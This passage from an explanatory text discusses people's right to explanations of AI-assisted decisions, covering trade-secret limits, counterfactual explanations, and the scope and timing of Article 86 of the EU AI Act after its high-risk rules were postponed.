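- A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

The suggestion about different data comes close to a counterfactual explanation. Marta's lender could follow it by telling her about the missing €4,000. The explanation would be true, but acting on it could still leave her worse off.

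Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance*, the right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 can therefore apply when a human makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern those made solely by machine.

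It is not entirely clear when people can start relying on Article 86. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify and govern Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but did not postpone Article 86. Formally, the right has therefore applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

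The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed rules begin to apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Operators of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that introduces a credit model in 2027 and does not change its design might therefore never have to give applicants an explanation under Article 86, and they would have to rely on the GDPR.
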